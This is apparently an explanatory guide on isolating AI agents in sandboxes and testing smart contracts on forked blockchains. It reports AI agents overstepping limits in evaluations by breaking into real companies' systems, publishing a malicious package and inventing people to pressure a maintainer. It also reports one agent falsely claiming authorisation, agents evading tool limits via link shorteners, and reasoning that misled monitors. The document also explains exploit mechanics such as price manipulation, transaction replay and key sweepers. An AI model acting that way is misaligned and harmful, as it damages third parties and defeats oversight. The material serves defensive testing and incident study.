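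Finally, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing each supporting service that high-risk sandboxes can still reach. These sandboxes may use a cached copy of the web when a job requires it, but no other internet service. The design addresses the right weakness, but OpenAI describes much of it as work in progress and hasn't published results showing how well it works.

The lending service could apply the same idea on a small scale. It could restrict the container's network, add a firewall rule on a separate machine that the agent can't configure, and have the package mirror connect only to the registry.

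### Anthropic's open test network

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into an organisation's real systems.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent gets a made-up scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden text, the flag. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told the agent in its prompts that there was no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do, they ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products.

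In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment by the same partner.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took a real company for the fictional target because the names were nearly the same, and copied and altered user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
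| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | The registry removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| An internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down on schedule, and it broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
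| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally cut off its own target and entered a third party's machine | It used up its allowance of text |

None of these models had to break out of a sandbox, because they already had internet access. The attacks in the first three incidents didn't need any complex flaw either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

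In one of the four cases, Opus 4.6 found that its target was unreachable and tried to abandon the task with a command meant for that purpose. The command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run.

### Why one in 23,501 is not a failure rate

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. This rate depends heavily on what Anthropic counted, so it may not be the chance that an agent will break into a stranger's systems.

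Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, in which Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the same company. Counting that exercise once gives three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Those runs include every one in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if it never found the connection or anything to attack, so the rate among agents that did get online is presumably higher. In everyday work the rate is probably much lower, because few people turn off an agent's filters and ask it to break into a machine.

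The July count was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic had used to search for runs with internet access missed a group of them. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, which Anthropic has engaged to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic then scanned a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell mostly because the scan added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which such incidents were unlikely.

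It is no easier to calculate a rate from other testers' records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models could arguably have mistaken a real website for part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat optimistic because the internal research model, the newest of the three then involved, had stopped without prompting.

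The September assessment is harsher. Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively in a way that justifies carrying on, and recklessness is a tendency to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm.

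The researchers questioned the models and read their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. Because a model's account of itself may not give the real cause of its actions, they also reran the models from chosen points in the incidents, changed the evidence the models saw and recorded what the models did.

Mythos 5 showed the clearest case of bias. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it showed the year as 2026. When security scanners later installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

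To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its chain of thought in only three cases, about 1%. The model could recognise the real internet quite well when it had no unfinished task.

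The reruns with altered evidence had different effects on the three models:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added strong signs that the network was real | It said much more often that the target might be real (88% instead of about 11%), but acted about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added one line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet | It always dropped that way of publishing the package, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
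| Internal research model | Nothing | It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | It always ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target about as often as before (67% instead of 69%) |
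| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the target's system that access was not permitted | It engaged in 23% of reruns, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It never engaged |

The 5.5% figure undermines July's optimism. The internal model stopped in the original run, but that may have been luck. Anthropic notes that the model might also have stopped later, but the reruns were too short to show this.

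By contrast, Opus 4.7 wrote openly that the website and its users were real, and assumed that the organisers had arranged this. It did not ask whether it was authorised while it was working. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had given it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. Shortly before a harmful step, the researchers told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Limits in an opening prompt might still keep an agent from starting down the wrong path, but an operator shouldn't count on them many hours later.

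Anthropic lists many weaknesses in these experiments. Other AI models classified most of the results. The reruns began partway through, so a model might have continued an attack only because the earlier text already contained one. Anthropic also looked for signs of unstated doubt in the models' internal activity, but calls those results inconclusive on their own. The comparisons between altered and unaltered runs are stronger evidence than any single percentage.

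The two explanations are compatible despite the change in tone. The open network explains how the models could reach outsiders, and the biased reasoning helps explain why the models continued for hours. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

### Where the simulation idea may come from

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's reasoning. One possible cause is that models train largely in simulated environments, which may bias them towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes in one phase of training, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites by pointing out that the sites weren't real. This reasoning becomes dangerous when the model applies it to a real website.

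Anthropic also concedes a mistake. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one its staff found more usable, which was trained without certain exercises that teach a model to accept a legitimate obstacle and stop. The company now believes that omitting them contributed to the model's conduct.

Newer models do better, although not well enough to leave a network open. Anthropic recreated the situation with an impossible task on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say what they would have done on the real internet. The test software is also designed to provoke bad behaviour, which raises all three figures.

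### Open on purpose at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its network so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The nine were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public.

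In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Nobody had told these agents that they were offline, so the false statement in Anthropic's prompts can't fully explain such behaviour, even if it made matters worse in Anthropic's own tests. AISI cannot yet say when its agents realised that they were acting on the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed.

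The two cases share other causes. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with a correct prompt. AISI had not forbidden the agents from using the internet against real people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

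AISI noticed its incident sooner than Anthropic, whose earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The activity at AISI began on 25 July, and security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls into its test environments, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

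According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise a test. A closed network has the same effect whichever explanation is right.

### Checks before a run

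Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules, and says it follows them too.

By default, the network is closed except for a connection to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. A test that needs the internet requires a separate arrangement with Anthropic, which first considers whether the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

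Testers have to check this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to get out. They should do this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

For safety, each task must have a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. Two of Anthropic's four incidents began when the target became unreachable. OpenAI found the same pattern in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed with one another. A task can also break halfway through, so an agent needs a working way to give up.

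Anthropic's last rule about prompts is to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model that finds a working connection can explain the contradiction by concluding that the internet is fake. The instruction still makes sense when the connection works. Prompts should also name the permitted targets and actions, which might have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company with the similar name.

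Ordinary customers don't have to follow these rules, but the lending service could adapt them at little cost. Before each job, a script inside the agent's container would:

1. Try to open a public website, which should fail.
2. Try to connect to the live database's address, which should also fail, even though the container has no password for it.
3. Download the date library from the package mirror, which should work, and then request an ordinary web page through the mirror, which should not.
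4. Connect to the test database and run one simple test, to confirm that the agent can do its job.

If any result is wrong, the job doesn't start. People are most likely to leave out the third check, which tests for an indirect route. A simple request like this would catch a badly configured mirror but not an unknown flaw in it.

### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's rules also require live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and it must alert a person and end the run when the agent goes outside that scope. How much a monitor catches depends considerably on which of these records it uses. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's repeated statements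 that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When it was given only the agent's actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Reasoning is still useful evidence. In the incident with the internal research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't written about it. But a record of the addresses an agent has contacted stays accurate even when the agent's reasoning is wrong about where it is. AISI discovered its incident through this kind of network traffic. If a sandbox should have no egress, a rule can end the run at the first outside connection without anyone having to judge what the agent meant.

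### Anthropic cuts live web access

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes further incidents of four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

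The link-shortening case is a small example of an indirect route. The fetching tool had rules about what it would retrieve, but a permitted outside service let the agent get around them.

According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is stronger than adding another instruction to the prompt, because an agent without a live connection can't submit a form to a real agency by mistake. But it makes the tests less realistic, since a saved copy of a website doesn't respond as the original would. It also covers only evaluations, while some of the October cases came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. Agents that staff use for online research still need web access, and there the limits of the fetching tool matter more.

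## What does a forked blockchain protect?

The lending service's agent can write the new interest formula and test it on invented customers with its network closed. But it can't find out what the formula would do to the 500 ether in the live smart contract, because any trial there would be a real transaction. The agent can try the formula on a forked chain, a private simulation that starts from a live blockchain's state at a chosen block and keeps every later change local, so if the agent empties an account on the fork, the live account keeps its ether.

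A forked chain copies only the ledger. It doesn't limit what the agent does with files, passwords or websites, so an agent working on a forked chain still needs a container.

### Accounts, keys and endpoints

Ethereum's ledger consists of accounts. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, each account has an address and four fields: a balance, a counter, and two checksums that identify its code and its stored data.

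The private key that signs an ordinary account's transactions is 64 hexadecimal characters long. The account's counter, called a nonce, gives each transaction a number that the network accepts only once. Without the nonce, the recipient of a payment could collect the money again by resending the same signed message.

A smart contract has an account too, but no private key. Its code controls its ether and runs only when a transaction triggers it. When a depositor in the lending service calls the withdrawal function, the contract calculates what it owes and pays that amount. If the formula is wrong, all the network's computers calculate and agree on the same wrong amount.

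Programs use a blockchain through an RPC endpoint, the network address of a computer that has a copy of the ledger. Through it they can check a balance, read a contract's data or submit a signed transaction. Reading requires no private key because the ledger is public. A simulated chain, such as a fork, has an endpoint that accepts the same requests, so the address in the settings of an agent's tools determines whether they work on the live chain or a fork.

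### Test networks and permanent splits

"Fork" can also mean a permanent split, in which some of a blockchain's users adopt new rules and the rest refuse. Both groups keep the shared history, but each then runs its own live ledger. After the DAO theft in 2016, the minority who rejected the rewritten balances kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. People who had owned ether before the split then had a balance on each ledger, and both had a market price. Ether on a forked chain for testing is worthless because it exists only in the simulation.

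A public test network is a shared blockchain whose currency has no value. Many independent computers run it, so a transaction there needs a proper signature and has to wait for a block. That makes it a good place to rehearse a release, but the lending service's contract and depositors aren't on it. Everyone can also see anything the agent publishes there, including a contract with an unfixed flaw.

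Chainstack's guide to local forks lists more drawbacks of test networks. Operators sometimes restart a test network and erase everything on it, test currency can be slow to obtain, and other developers' transactions can interfere with a test. Chainstack has a commercial interest in forks because it sells access to the RPC endpoints they must read from, but these complaints are familiar.

### From block N to a reset

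Developers used private chains for security work long before they had AI agents. Consensys Diligence's *How to Exploit Ethereum in a Virtual Environment* (2019) showed readers how to try out an attack on a personal blockchain called Ganache. Two common programs today are Anvil, which belongs to a toolkit called Foundry, and Hardhat. A fork works in much the same way in both:

1. **Choosing block N.** The developer starts the program with the address of a live RPC endpoint and, preferably, a block number. Without a number, the fork starts from a recent block, and a test may give a different result tomorrow. The endpoint needs historical data if block N is old.
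2. **Fetching live data on demand.** The program doesn't download the whole ledger. When a transaction on the fork needs a value, such as a contract's balance, the program requests that value from the endpoint as it stood at block N and saves it for next time. Hardhat's *Forking other networks* reports that fixing the block number made tests up to 20 times faster, because the program could reuse what it had saved.
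3. **Storing changes locally.** If a transaction changes the balance, the program records the new figure on the developer's machine and sends nothing to the live chain.
4. **Producing blocks.** By default, the program creates a new block as soon as a transaction arrives. Hardhat's *Simulated Networks by EDR* explains that a single process runs the chain, so there are no other computers to reach agreement with. The developer can also have blocks appear at fixed intervals or only on command.
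5. **Going back.** A snapshot marks the fork's current state, and the developer can later return to it. A reset discards all local changes and starts again from block N.

Because of the second and third steps, a read on the fork returns the local value if one was written, and otherwise the live value at block N. Nethereum's *Forking Live Networks* describes this order for its own forking tool, which it presents as the same concept as Anvil's and Hardhat's. Database branches use the same technique, called copy-on-write.

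The rule also means the fork doesn't follow the live chain. If a customer deposits 3 ether in the live contract after block N, the fork never shows the deposit. Its own block N+1 contains only the agent's transactions. *On-chain fuzzing with state forking*, a guide to the testing tool Echidna, likewise says that the tool may raise the block number during a test but fetches live data only from the block the user chose.

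Resetting is easy to get wrong. According to Foundry's *RPC method reference*, the command `anvil_reset` without further details turns off the fork and leaves an empty chain. To restore the copy, the agent has to name the fork in the command. The lending contract's address has no code on the empty chain, and Ethereum treats a plain call to such an address as a success. An agent that checks only whether its transaction succeeded could conclude that a broken withdrawal function works.

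The two programs also use different chain IDs, the numbers normally included in signed transactions to identify the blockchain they are valid on. Anvil uses the live chain's ID by default, according to Foundry's *Forking*. The current version of Hardhat uses the ID in the developer's settings "for security reasons", since a live network might accept a transaction signed for a fork with the same ID.

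### Powers that exist only in the simulator

Because a fork runs in one program on the developer's machine, that program can accept commands to ignore the rules that the live network enforces. Foundry's reference lists dozens, including these:

| Anvil command | What it does | A use at the lending service |
|---|---|---|
| `anvil_setBalance` | Sets an account's ether to any amount | Give a test depositor 1,000 ether to pay in |
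| `anvil_impersonateAccount` | Lets the user send transactions from an account without its private key | Act as the contract's administrator or as a real depositor |
| `anvil_increaseTime` | Moves the clock forward | See a year's interest in a few seconds |
| `anvil_setStorageAt` | Overwrites one item of a contract's stored data | Backdate a deposit |

The second command is the most useful for isolation. The agent can switch the contract on the fork to a new interest calculation without the administrator's private key, because the program skips the signature check. The company can therefore keep the key out of the agent's container and still let the agent rehearse the whole upgrade.

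Anvil also creates ten accounts with 10,000 simulated ether each, so most tests don't need a real account. Foundry's *Anvil* warns that these accounts' private keys are public and recommends using different ones when forking the live network.

### A withdrawal that empties the contract

The lending service puts its fork in a second container, next to the test database. The fork connects to a live endpoint, and the agent's container can reach only the fork. The contract's withdrawal function pays depositors the amount the formula calculates, or the contract's whole balance if that is smaller. The agent has again failed to divide the yearly rate by 365.

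1. The agent takes a snapshot of the fork at block N.
2. It adds its new calculation to the fork. Acting as the administrator, it switches the contract to that calculation.
3. It picks a real depositor who paid in 10 ether 73 days before block N, and moves the clock forward by eight days.
4. Acting as this depositor, it withdraws everything. After 81 days at 5% a year, the contract should pay about 10.11 ether. At 5% a day, the amount owed comes to about 520 ether, so the contract pays out all 500.
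5. The agent sees the empty contract and returns to the snapshot.

If the depositor's own account held 2 ether at block N, the balances are as follows, leaving out the small transaction fees:

| Moment | Contract on the fork | Depositor on the fork | Live contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| At block N | 500 | 2 | 500 |
| After the withdrawal | 0 | 502 | 500 |
| After the return to the snapshot | 500 | 2 | 500 |

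The fork initially had no local value for the contract's balance, so it showed the live balance of 500 ether. The withdrawal set the local balance to zero. Reverting to the snapshot removed that local value, the faulty calculation and the eight extra days, so the fork showed 500 ether again. Resetting the fork to block N would have done the same.

The company's original tests had missed this mistake, but one withdrawal on the fork exposed it because the fork contained a real deposit with a real date. After adding the division, the agent can repeat the test for every depositor from the same starting point. It needs a new snapshot for each test because Anvil can return to a snapshot only once.

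Nothing on the fork moves to production by itself. The company has to repeat the switch on the live chain, in a transaction signed with the real administrator's key. By then, the live contract may have new depositors and a different balance.

### What an empty test chain lacks

Anvil and Hardhat can also start an empty chain, which needs no connection to a live endpoint. According to Hardhat, such a chain contains little more than Ethereum's built-in functions and the test accounts in the developer's settings. This is enough to test a formula, but many contracts depend on others, and the developer has to write a stand-in for each of those.

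A stand-in can hide a serious flaw. Suppose the lending service accepts a token, a currency that another smart contract keeps track of, as security for loans. It lends up to half of the token's value and takes the price from an exchange contract with a pool of 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens. The price is the ratio of the two amounts, so one token costs 0.001 ether. With each trade, the exchange adjusts the amounts so that their product stays the same. An attacker could use it like this:

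1. The attacker pays 1,000 ether into the pool and receives 500,000 tokens. The pool now has 2,000 ether and 500,000 tokens, and the price has risen fourfold to 0.004 ether.
2. The attacker pledges 250,000 tokens to the lending service. At the new price they appear to be worth 1,000 ether, so the contract lends its entire 500 ether.
3. The attacker sells the other 250,000 tokens back to the pool for about 667 ether.

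The attacker has spent 1,000 ether and received about 1,167. The lending service is left with tokens that were worth 250 ether before the attack. The attacker doesn't need to own the 1,000 ether, because some contracts offer flash loans, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

On an empty chain, a developer would probably write a stand-in exchange that always returns a price of 0.001 ether per token. The contract would then lend 125 ether against 250,000 tokens, and the test would pass. On a fork, the exchange has its real reserves, and a large purchase moves the price much as it would on the live chain.

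*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 23% of 541 real attacks on smart contracts to price manipulation. It runs its tests on forks because an earlier benchmark, EVMbench, used blank local chains without real balances or pool reserves.

Forks save work in ordinary tests too. An example in Foundry's *Fork Testing* gives a test account ten ether's worth of tokens, deposits them with Aave, a large lending service on Ethereum, and borrows 1,000 units of a dollar-based currency against them. The test takes only a few lines of code because Aave's contracts, the currency and the prices are already on the fork.

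### SCONE-bench: 405 contracts on private forks

Researchers can use forks to measure, without risking anyone's money, how well AI agents steal from smart contracts. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The contracts came from Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, Binance Smart Chain and Base. The researchers left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, since an agent couldn't repeat those by studying code.

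For each attempt, the test software started a Docker container running a fork of the blockchain at a block chosen for that contract. The agent received the contract's source code and information such as its balances. It could use a file editor and a command line, which had Foundry's programs, Python and a program that finds the best route for exchanging one token for another. It also had 1,000,000 ether or BNB, depending on the chain. One command can create that balance on a fork, while buying a million ether would have cost over $2 billion at April 2026 prices.

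The agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that exploited it. The test software then ran the script and compared the agent's balance before and after. An attempt succeeded only if the agent gained at least 0.1 ether or BNB, a threshold that ruled out tiny profits from price differences between exchanges.

Ten models each had eight attempts to steal from each of the 405 contracts, or 32,400 attempts in total. At least one model succeeded on 207 of the contracts (51%), and the simulated proceeds came to $550.1 million at the exchange rates on the days of the real attacks. None of the attempts touched a live contract, and because each container had its own fork, an agent that drained a contract did not affect the next agent's copy.

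The $550.1 million is a poor guide to what an attacker could earn, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable. The models might also have read about the older attacks during training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%, for at most $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the total depends heavily on which attacks were in the sample. Two of the models also found two previously unknown flaws among 2,849 recently published contracts, again on a simulated chain.

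In one case, the live state in the forks revealed a difference between two attacks that would have looked equally good on a blank chain with one copy of the contract. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both exploited a contract called FPC, but Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 had searched for other places with the same weakness and, for example, drained every pool that traded the vulnerable token.

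### Results from 2026

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results from an updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts that were attacked after 1 January 2026, the latest date in any tested model's training data. Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for $35 million in simulated proceeds, about 75% more than the next-best model. Twelve is a small sample, but the best model in 2025 had exploited only 13 of the 20 contracts that were new to it.

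CyberChainBench followed in June with stricter scoring. Its agents were told which function was at fault and what kind of flaw it had, and they had 30 minutes to write the attack. An agent's score was its profit as a percentage of the real attacker's, capped at 100%. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 43.7% over 200 contracts and making $57.4 million in simulated profit, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. This score can't be compared directly with SCONE-bench's 51%, which counted any gain above the threshold and combined the successes of ten models. Developers have released stronger models since both tests, so current agents would probably score higher.

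The same combination of Codex and GPT-5.5 scored only 23.4% at repairing flawed contracts. A successful repair had to block the original attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs left the contract working for ordinary users. A fork makes it possible to test the legitimate transactions because it has the accounts and balances they relied on.

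A fork has to fetch live data as it runs, so these tests couldn't cut off network access completely. Huang and colleagues put each container behind a proxy that allowed connections to the services that run the models, websites that publish contracts' source code, and RPC endpoints with historical data. The proxy blocked everything else, including services that handle transactions waiting to enter a live blockchain.

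## How can work on a forked blockchain cause real losses or mislead?

A forked chain keeps its own changes local, but a signature an agent makes there may also be valid on the live chain. The agent's workspace may also contain a live private key or a connection to the live network. Any of these can cost somebody real money. A fork can also produce a wrong result, which causes a loss later when the company signs a live transaction because it worked in the test.

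### Replaying a transaction on the live chain

Somebody who gets a copy of a transaction that an agent signed for a fork can try submitting it to the live network, which is known as a replay. The live network accepts the transaction if four things fit:

1. The transaction has the live network's chain ID.
2. Its nonce is the next one due for the sender's live account.
3. The live account has enough ether for the payment and the fee.
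4. The fee is high enough for the current block.

A transaction from the fork often has a valid nonce and a sufficient balance on the live chain too, because the fork copied both from the live account. If the account has sent nothing on the live chain since block N, its first transaction on the fork has the nonce required for its next live transaction.

Suppose the lending service's developer gives the agent the administrator's real key for its tests, instead of having it impersonate the administrator. On an Anvil fork, the agent signs one transaction that adds the faulty interest calculation and another that switches the contract to it. Both signed transactions end up in a public test log. A depositor copies them and submits them to the live network in the same order. Ethereum derives a new contract's address from its creator's address and nonce, so the faulty calculation gets the same address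 as on the fork, and the switch works. The live contract now adds 5% interest a day, and a depositor who paid in 10 ether 73 days ago can withdraw about 352 ether.

The chain ID is meant to prevent this. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-155*, proposed it after Ethereum's split, so that people could send transactions that worked on Ethereum but not on Ethereum Classic. Until then, a signature covered six items: the nonce, the fee rate, the limit on computation, the recipient, the amount and any attached data. Under the new rule it also covers the chain ID. The signature consists of three numbers, and the one called v shows which chain it is for:

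v = 2 × chain ID + 35 or v = 2 × chain ID + 36

On Ethereum, whose chain ID is 1, a signature's v value is 37 or 38, depending on a mathematical detail of the signature. With chain ID 31337, which is common on test chains, v is 62709 or 62710. A thief can't just replace 62709 with 37, because the network's computers would then check the signature against a message containing chain ID 1, which the agent never signed. The calculation would give a different sender address, almost certainly one with no ether.

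Newer transaction types store the chain ID in a separate field, with the same effect. The old signatures, in which v is 27 or 28, contain no chain ID and remain valid under Buterin's rule. Chainstack reports that most modern nodes reject them over public endpoints, but this is a node policy, not a blockchain rule.

### Which chain ID does a fork use?

Anvil keeps the live chain's ID, while Hardhat uses the one in the developer's settings. Hardhat's *Reference* for the previous version gives 31337 as the default. Tenderly and BlockSec, which host forks for customers, offer a different ID as protection. Tenderly puts 999 in front of the live chain's number by default. BlockSec's *Anti Replay* describes an option that changes the ID to 999 followed by a number the customer chooses.

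| Tool | Chain ID for a fork of Ethereum | Can its signed transactions work on the live chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Anvil | 1, unless the user changes it | Yes |
| Hardhat | 31337, unless the user changes it | Not with the default ID |
| Tenderly | 9991, unless the user changes it | Not with the default ID |
| BlockSec | 999 and a chosen number, if the user turns protection on | Presumably yes, if protection is off |

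BlockSec and Tenderly both warn of replay, but neither cites an actual theft, so how often it happens is unclear. An Anvil user can easily prevent it by adding `--chain-id 31337` when starting the fork. Impersonation is safer still, because it leaves no valid signature to replay.

A separate chain ID also lets users and programs tell the fork from the live chain. Tenderly warns that wallets such as MetaMask may mistake a fork for the live network if both have the same ID. Other programs can make the same mistake. *EIP-695* (Ardis, Tang and colleagues, 2017) defines a request for an endpoint's chain ID, which programs are expected to use to identify the chain. If the lending service's fork uses 31337, a test script can request the ID and stop unless it gets that number. A default Anvil fork returns 1, the same as the live chain.

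According to Foundry, however, changing the ID can affect a test, because signed messages typically include it and a contract that checks them may behave differently. Signed messages also need protection against replay. One kind, called a permit, lets somebody else move the signer's tokens. Whoever submits the permit pays the fee, so a permit signed on a fork with chain ID 1 could work on the live chain even if the signer's account has no ether. A single permit can expose a large sum. According to Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks cryptocurrency fraud, the largest single phishing theft of 2025 took $6.5 million with one permit signature, though it relied on deception rather than replay.

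### Live private keys in the workspace

Giving the fork a different chain ID doesn't help if the agent connects to the live network by mistake. The sample settings file in Hardhat's *Network Management* lists a simulated network and the live one side by side, so an agent can reach the wrong chain by choosing the wrong name. Chainstack notes that two widely used programming libraries take the chain ID from the connected network, so a script written for the fork would sign a valid live transaction if it were connected to the live network.

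The mistake costs nothing if the agent has no key to a live account, which is another reason to use impersonation for every test. When the company wants to make a live change, a person or a credential broker outside the container can check and sign the transaction.

Thieves systematically exploit leaked keys. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Swept My ETH?*, studied a technique that became possible in May 2025, when Ethereum began to let ordinary accounts run a smart contract's code. The owner signs a "delegation" that names the contract. A thief who has the private key can sign one too:

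1. The thief publishes a "sweeper", a contract that forwards any ether it receives to the thief.
2. With the leaked key, the thief delegates the victim's account to the sweeper.
3. Somebody sends ether to the account, perhaps months later.
4. The sweeper's code runs as part of the same transaction and passes the ether on. Some versions take the account's existing balance as well.

The researchers compared these delegations with a published collection of 4,189 addresses whose keys had leaked. In October 2025 alone, attackers had targeted 4,050 of them, or 96.7%. The attackers may have used the same collection, so a key leaked in an obscure log could go unnoticed for longer. Profits were modest. Over ten months, the sweepers took about 123 ether, against costs of up to 49 ether. But delegating an account is cheap enough for attackers to do it in bulk, so an empty account is no safer, and its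 next deposit may be stolen.

### An upstream endpoint that also accepts transactions

A fork has to read from a live RPC endpoint, and the same endpoint usually accepts signed transactions. An agent that can read the fork's settings can find the endpoint's address and use it directly. If the agent also has a live key, it can spend real money. Even without one, it can submit a signed transaction it finds in a log. The address often includes the access code for a paid account, so the agent could also use up the company's quota.

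The lending service already runs its fork in a separate container, and only that container can reach the live endpoint. The service can add a filter that passes on requests for balances, code, stored data and blocks, and refuses everything else. Huang and colleagues write that their benchmark's proxy prevents agents from interacting with live protocols. A list of approved addresses can't prevent this on its own if one of the addresses accepts transactions, although an agent with no funded account has little to send.

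A filter that blocks only listed requests can miss a dangerous one. The program veto, described in Docs.rs' *veto 0.1.0*, sits in front of Anvil or another Ethereum node and blocks requests by name. Its sample settings block `eth_sendTransaction`, which asks a node to sign a transaction with a key that the node holds, but not `eth_sendRawTransaction`, which submits a transaction that is already signed. The sample is meant to illustrate use on test chains, but someone who copied it to guard a live endpoint would leave the more important request open. A list of permitted requests avoids this problem because it blocks anything the developer forgot to include.

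### Real ether sent to a test account

The private keys to the standard test accounts in Hardhat and Anvil are public. Hardhat warns users never to send real ether to its test accounts. Bots are probably watching these addresses on the live network to withdraw whatever arrives.

An agent could make this mistake when it turns a test script into a release script. Suppose the lending service's script makes the first test account the administrator because that was convenient on the fork, and nobody changes it before the release. Anyone can look up that account's key, use it to replace the live contract's calculation with their own, and withdraw the 500 ether.

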